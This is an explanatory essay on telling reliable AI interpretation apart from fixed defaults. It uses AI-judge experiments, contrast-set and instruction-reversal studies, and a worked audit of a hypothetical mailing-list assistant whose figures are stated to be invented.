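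In the first experiment, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the judgment under appeal was consistent with an earlier decision and whether the defendant, whose character was legally irrelevant, came across as sympathetic.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. The earlier decision strongly affected its rulings, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but the professional judges had done the opposite. Several prompts failed to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge.

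GPT-4o's approach was therefore stable in the sense that it was hard to change. Whether it was correct depends on how much weight the precedent deserved. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Ignoring the defendant's charm is easier to justify, because the law did not make charm relevant.

### GPT-5 and a car accident

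The second experiment had a clearer legal answer. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The judges had to work out which state's law applied, which could determine whether the injured person's compensation was capped.

Klerman and Spamann varied three details:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, which determined whether the judge should apply a rule or a standard. The rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. The standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.
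- The location of the accident and the state where both parties lived switched between Kansas and Nebraska.
- The more sympathetic party was either the person suing or the person being sued.

An error here is a decision that departs from the law the court should have applied. For example, according to the 2021 draft of the study, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to limit it. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. They found no sign that sympathy affected them, unlike in the war crimes case.

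Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), and Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the AI applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

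This is good evidence that GPT-5 understood the legal question, because it changed its answer when a relevant detail changed, and the researchers could check each answer against legal doctrine that existed before the test. Consistency alone would not have shown this. A model that applied Kansas law every time would also have been perfectly consistent, but it would have been wrong whenever the court's location and the facts pointed to Nebraska.

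The answer key is more certain for the rule than for the standard. Once a judge knows where the accident happened, the rule leaves little to decide. The standard requires weighing a case's connections to different states, and reasonable judges may weigh them differently. In a summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) observe that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the accident's location. Some may have confused the two approaches, while others may have thought the location mattered most. Scoring both groups' choices as errors assumes that the standard has one correct result in this case.

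Posner doubts that strict consistency makes a good judge. He pointed out in the lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In his view, human judging also draws on experience and social context, which published opinions don't fully record. A model trained on those opinions learns the official reasons for decisions, which may differ from the real ones.

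His doubt means that GPT-5's perfect score measures how well it followed the doctrine, and people can disagree about whether a judge should always follow it. But the doubt doesn't excuse every departure from the law, since a judge who misreads the facts has made a mistake whatever one thinks of judicial discretion.

### Two consistent models with opposite advice

Another legal question without an agreed answer is whether a company should break a contract to sell something if a better offer would let it compensate the first buyer for the loss and still come out ahead. Some legal scholars think it should, while others think a promise should count for more.

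*The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, from Vanderbilt Law School, describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave advice 158,388 times on whether to keep or break a contract. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it 3.9% of the time.

GPT-5 was as consistent here as in the car accident case, where the researchers had grounds in legal doctrine to call its answers correct. But a company that asked only GPT-5 here would get the same advice every time and might think the question was settled, and so might a company that asked only Claude.

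## How to tell a fixed bias from reliable interpretation

An assistant that interprets requests well and one that keeps using the same default can look identical when a tester repeats or rewords the requests. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), models searched scripts that automate software builds for signs of poor design. They gave the same label in 97–100% of repeat runs. Reformatting the scripts or adding comments, which should make no difference, changed their overall scores by less than 0.6 percentage points. But most of their errors persisted across runs, and majority voting did not help.

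An audit can tell the two kinds of assistant apart by bringing in evidence from outside the runs:

1. Decide what will count as a correct reading before seeing any output.
2. Ask people who have not seen the model's answers to label a random sample of the stable cases.
3. Check whether the errors point the same way.
4. Change a detail that should change the reading, and see whether it does.
5. Look for evidence that goes wrong for different reasons than the model does.

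Suppose a company supplies the mailing-list assistant to many shops. It collects 200 requests to remove customers, each from a different owner, and runs every request ten times on fresh copies of the list, once as written and nine times in fair paraphrases. For 180 requests, at least nine of the ten runs give the same reading. (All the figures for this company are invented.)

### Fixing the standard first

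As before, an owner's intention decides what is correct. The company writes this down, along with how it will treat an owner who has no preference.

It does this first because the assistant's output can change what a tester considers correct. "No purchases in a year" is a sensible reading of "inactive". A tester who has already seen that reading might decide that what most people would understand is good enough, and so count an error as a success.

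The company should also settle the wording of its test prompts in advance. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result varies the prompt until the model gives the answer they want.

This step finds no errors by itself, and a badly chosen standard will distort all the later ones.

### Labelling the stable cases

The company asks the owners of the 20 unstable requests what they meant, because the varying outputs already suggest that the assistant may have misread them. It then draws 60 of the 180 stable requests at random and asks their owners which customers they wanted off the list. It doesn't show them what the assistant did, because an owner who sees a plausible list may accept it as close enough. It draws the requests at random because a tester who picks odd-looking ones will probably overestimate the error rate.

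The assistant misread nine of the 60 requests, or 15%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a percentage, gives the range of error rates that fit this result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.15$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval for requests of this kind in general runs from about 8% to 26%. For these 180 requests alone, it is slightly narrower, about 9% to 24%, because the company has already checked a third of them.

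Even if a sample of 60 stable requests had contained no errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 5%. If the assistant misreads 5% of stable requests, the chance of finding no errors in 60 is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 labels with no errors.

A random sample can also miss rare mistakes that do great damage. The company could separately sample requests to erase records permanently and report their error rate on its own. It can also use the same labels for the conformal calibration described earlier.

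### Which way the errors point

In eight of the nine errors, the assistant removed people who had not bought anything recently when the owner meant closed accounts. The ninth owner wanted to drop out-of-date addresses, and the assistant removed closed accounts. Sorting all 60 cases by what the owner meant reveals more than the list of errors does:

| What the owner meant | Assistant removed people with no recent purchase | Assistant removed closed accounts | Assistant did something else |
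|---|---|---|---|
| No recent purchase | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed account | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Something else | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The assistant never made the opposite mistake. If it had been confusing the two meanings at random, we would expect some of the 38 owners in the top row to have lost their closed accounts instead. The average also hides that all the errors affected owners who meant closed accounts. They got the wrong list in 8 of 19 cases (42%), although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%.

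Eight matching errors out of nine are stronger evidence of bias when there are more ways to be wrong. With three equally likely wrong readings, at least eight of the nine errors would match by chance only 0.3% of the time. With two, this would happen about 4% of the time.

Nine errors in nine different directions would look more like noise across requests, such as isolated confusions or labellers' mistakes. Each error would still be stable, so voting would not remove it, and no single correction would fix them all.

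The direction of the errors doesn't show what caused them. Training may have given the model a strong default, or the customer list may have a column for the last purchase but none for account status.

### Changing one detail

The 38 correct readings in the top row are ambiguous evidence, because an assistant that always removed people with no recent purchase would also have got them right. A contrast pair can help distinguish this fixed bias from reliable interpretation. One version of a request might begin "Forty people closed their accounts last week" and the other "Forty people haven't ordered since last year". Both continue "Please remove the inactive customers."

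The company compares the result with what happens when only the wording changes:

| | Reading changes when the meaning changes | Reading stays when the meaning changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading stays when only the wording changes** | Reliable interpretation | Fixed default |
| **Reading changes when only the wording changes** | Reacts to almost any edit | Reacts to the wrong details |

Ordinary tests of stability cover only the rows of this table.

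*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tested language models on questions from ten datasets and on versions edited by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. For example, one passage describes Tom as an alcoholic, which makes it likely that he drinks every other night, while the edited passage gives him very healthy habits, which makes it unlikely. The strictest score, contrast consistency, counts a success only if the model gets every version of a question right. Performance dropped by up to 25% on the edited questions.

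"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends writing a contrast set's edits without looking at any model's answers, because otherwise the test becomes skewed towards one model's quirks. Contrast sets also have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can show that a model draws a distinction in the wrong place but can't confirm that it draws every distinction correctly, because nobody can write all the possible variations.

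Some tests of this kind don't need an answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pairs invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, with directional tests, where an edit should shift the output a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive. Google's commercial service failed tests like this one 34.6% of the time. These tests take little effort, but like resampling, they check only coherence. *JevBench* (2026) advises reading coherence scores alongside a test of accuracy.

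### How strong defaults can be

Reversing an instruction is a blunt way to expose a default. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models ordinary questions and then the same questions with an instruction to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer. They measured how often a model still gave the ordinary answer, counting only questions it had got right the first time:

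$$\text{failure rate} = P(\hat y_{\text{reversed}} = y \mid \hat y_{\text{standard}} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the ordinary right answer and each $\hat y$ is the model's answer under one of the instructions. On a school reading test, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) had a failure rate of 96%, and the largest (27 billion) had a failure rate of 4%. Under the ordinary instruction alone, the small model's right answers would have made it seem to be following instructions.

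The multiple-choice test counted each model's first token as its answer, so the models could not reason first, which may have made the small ones look worse. Larger models did not always do better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model more often ignored the instruction to double the answer than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

Stronger models show a milder version of the problem. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow rules such as those in a project's instruction files. They also ran tasks with a rule left out to see what an agent does by default. All 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed the default than on the full set. Because these rules make up about half of the full score, models scored about 12 points lower on them than on the remaining rules,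 on average. Some of this gap may arise because the opposing rules are harder for other reasons. The researchers also relied on judgment, without evidence from a run, to label whether some rules opposed the default.

The mailing-list company could use the same method by asking the assistant to "tidy up the mailing list", with no hint about whom to remove, and seeing whom it removes. It could then focus its contrast pairs on requests that call for a different reading.

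A strong default can even improve the results of a robustness test. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 well-known programming exercises and ran the models' programs on the original tests. When they deleted most of an exercise's description, the programs still passed about 85% of the time, probably because the models recognized the exercise. When the researchers swapped a crucial word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs stopped passing the original tests.

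Even that 54% may be too high, because broken programs also counted as having adapted. But the original function name often remained in the prompt and pointed to the old task. Replacing it with a neutral name raised the figure to about 66%.

### Noticing a change without following it

A model can detect a changed detail in a problem and still solve the familiar version. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered math problems and classic puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never grows. A model trained to reason at length treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

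To separate failures to understand a new condition from failures to follow it, Jang and colleagues scored only the attempts whose early reasoning reflected the condition. On altered competition problems, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B was right in 59% of those attempts and the reasoning model QwQ-32B in 49%, even though QwQ picked up the new conditions more often. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so the difference between the models is uncertain. Even so, a model's correct restatement of a request is weak evidence that it will act on it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar weakness in 11 models, the best of which solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on altered ones.

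Models can also change their answers too readily. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, gave GPT-5.2 criminal cases and asked which statutes applied. When they changed a legally important fact, the model scored 74% for changing its answer. But when they added misleading material that should have made no difference, it kept its answer only about 6% of the time. The material was meant to manipulate the model, so ordinary rewording would probably change fewer answers.

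The 74% is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure counts any change of answer as a success, right or wrong. A model that picked statutes at random would score well. A contrast pair is convincing only if the model also gives the right reading for the new version and keeps its answer when nothing important has changed.

The most useful test for the company is to add the sentence about closed accounts to the eight misread requests. If the assistant then gets most of them right, context can override its default, and the company can encourage owners to provide context. If it still removes people who have stopped buying, better instructions from owners may not be enough.

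### Evidence that fails for different reasons

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) explains why some kinds of agreement are stronger evidence than others. It defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Methods can be more or less independent, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Resampling a model's answer to the same prompt is at the reliability end. Rewording the prompt is slightly closer to the validity end, and using a second model is closer still, though models often share mistakes.

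One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The correlations were:

- 0.82 for the reliability of the courtesy ratings
- 0.74 between classmates' ratings of courtesy and their ratings of honesty
- 0.13 between classmates' ratings of courtesy and the courtesy score from the word test.

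The ratings were reliable, but they may have measured little more than whether classmates thought well of a child. The word test was unreliable, so the low correlation is not entirely due to the ratings.

Campbell and Fiske therefore ask for both convergent evidence, that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant evidence, that measures of different traits give different results. A contrast pair is a simple way to look for discriminant evidence. The assistant's lists for "closed accounts", "people who have stopped buying" and "our lowest spenders" should differ, and if they are nearly identical, the assistant is ignoring the distinction.

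The format of a test can still produce misleading agreement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. One widely reported measure of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. If two multiple-choice tests rate a model as a good interpreter, they may partly be measuring how well it answers multiple-choice questions.

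The company has three sources of evidence that don't depend on a model:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's answer | What this owner meant | She may have forgotten, or changed her mind since |
| A survey of other owners | How people in the trade understand the words | They don't know her situation |
| What happens after the next mailing | Practical harm | Some mistakes leave no trace |

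Outcomes would reveal only one of the two errors this misreading causes. Someone who closed an account and still gets emails may complain, but a loyal customer whom the assistant removed gets no emails and may never notice.

If all three sources support the assistant's reading, it can only be wrong if they are all wrong for different reasons, which is less likely than ten runs sharing an error. Disagreement between the sources is also useful. If other owners share the assistant's reading but the author meant something else, the assistant should probably have asked what the author meant.

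### Three numbers to report

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, whose finance tests found that 60% of errors were stable, recommend labelling a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field. They also propose that anyone who uses agreement to filter answers should report three numbers, broken down by the kind of change made to the prompts:

- **The error rate among accepted answers.** For the company, this is 15%.
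- **The share of all errors that are stable.** The sample suggests about 27 errors among the 180 stable requests. Suppose the owners of the 20 unstable requests say that the assistant's most common reading was wrong in 12 cases. About 27 of 39 errors, or 69%, are then stable.
- **The share of stable errors in which every version produced the same wrong answer.** If all ten runs agreed in six of the nine errors, this is 67%.

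An owner can use the first number to judge how far to trust a stable list. The company can use the second to see how many mistakes it would miss by checking only unstable requests. The third depends heavily on how strictly the tester defines stability, as in the finance tests.

None of the three includes the sample size or the direction of the errors. A shop owner would learn more from "Nine errors in 60, eight of them the same misreading" than from "15%".

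### Answers that state their interpretation

An assistant can make misreadings easier to catch by saying how it understood the request and what else the request might mean. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to do this. Given the request "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, each with a line explaining the interpretation.

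Nobody had to write the interpretations for training. The researchers needed only questions with one or more accepted answers, and used a different reward for each kind:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{accepted answers}}, \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{answers given}}$$

The first rewards the model for covering every accepted answer. The second penalizes it for inventing extra meanings for a clear question.

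The table shows how often each model found all the accepted answers to an ambiguous question. The small model has 4 billion parameters and the large one has 235 billion. The large model's figure is for the better of its two versions.

| Test | Small model, prompted | Large model, prompted | Small model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 45.5% | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| Database requests | 3.8% | 18.3% | 74.1% |
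| Database requests from a collection not used in training | 9.3% | 38.2% | 49.1% |

Saparina and Lapata also drew several separate answers from a model, but these did not recover the full range of meanings. This fits with *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that most models strongly favour one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence after being trained to follow instructions.

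The trained model often suggested too many answers. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of its answers matched the accepted one. People judged that its stated interpretations fitted its answers about 90% of the time, but that doesn't show that a user would have meant any of them. Some of the interpretations were just the question repeated or a statement that it was ambiguous.

When an owner picks from a list of interpretations, her choice also gives the company a label at almost no cost. But she chooses after seeing the assistant's suggestions, and some owners will accept the first one listed, so the company still needs its blind sample.

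### Costs, shared habits and undecided owners

Labels cost money, though perhaps less than people expect. Gardner and colleagues produced about 1,000 edited test questions in roughly a person-week for many of their datasets. At that pace, 60 questions would take between two and three hours, but contacting 60 shop owners would take longer. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. A company that can afford only a few labels should use them for the cases where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

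A more serious objection is that the people labelling may share the model's bias. Suppose the company had asked its own staff to label the requests, and they also took "inactive" to mean "no recent purchases". The eight shared misreadings would have counted as correct, leaving one error in 60, or less than 2%. Hiding the assistant's answers or checking that two staff members agreed would not have revealed the errors, because the staff would have made the same mistake independently. The company can test for this by having staff label some requests whose owners have already explained what they meant.

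Some owners may not know what they meant. The form should let them answer "either would be fine" or "I hadn't decided", so that they don't have to invent an intention afterwards. If they choose the first answer, neither reading counts as an error. If they choose the second, the company has nothing to score and should report the request separately. The assistant would have done best to ask about those requests.
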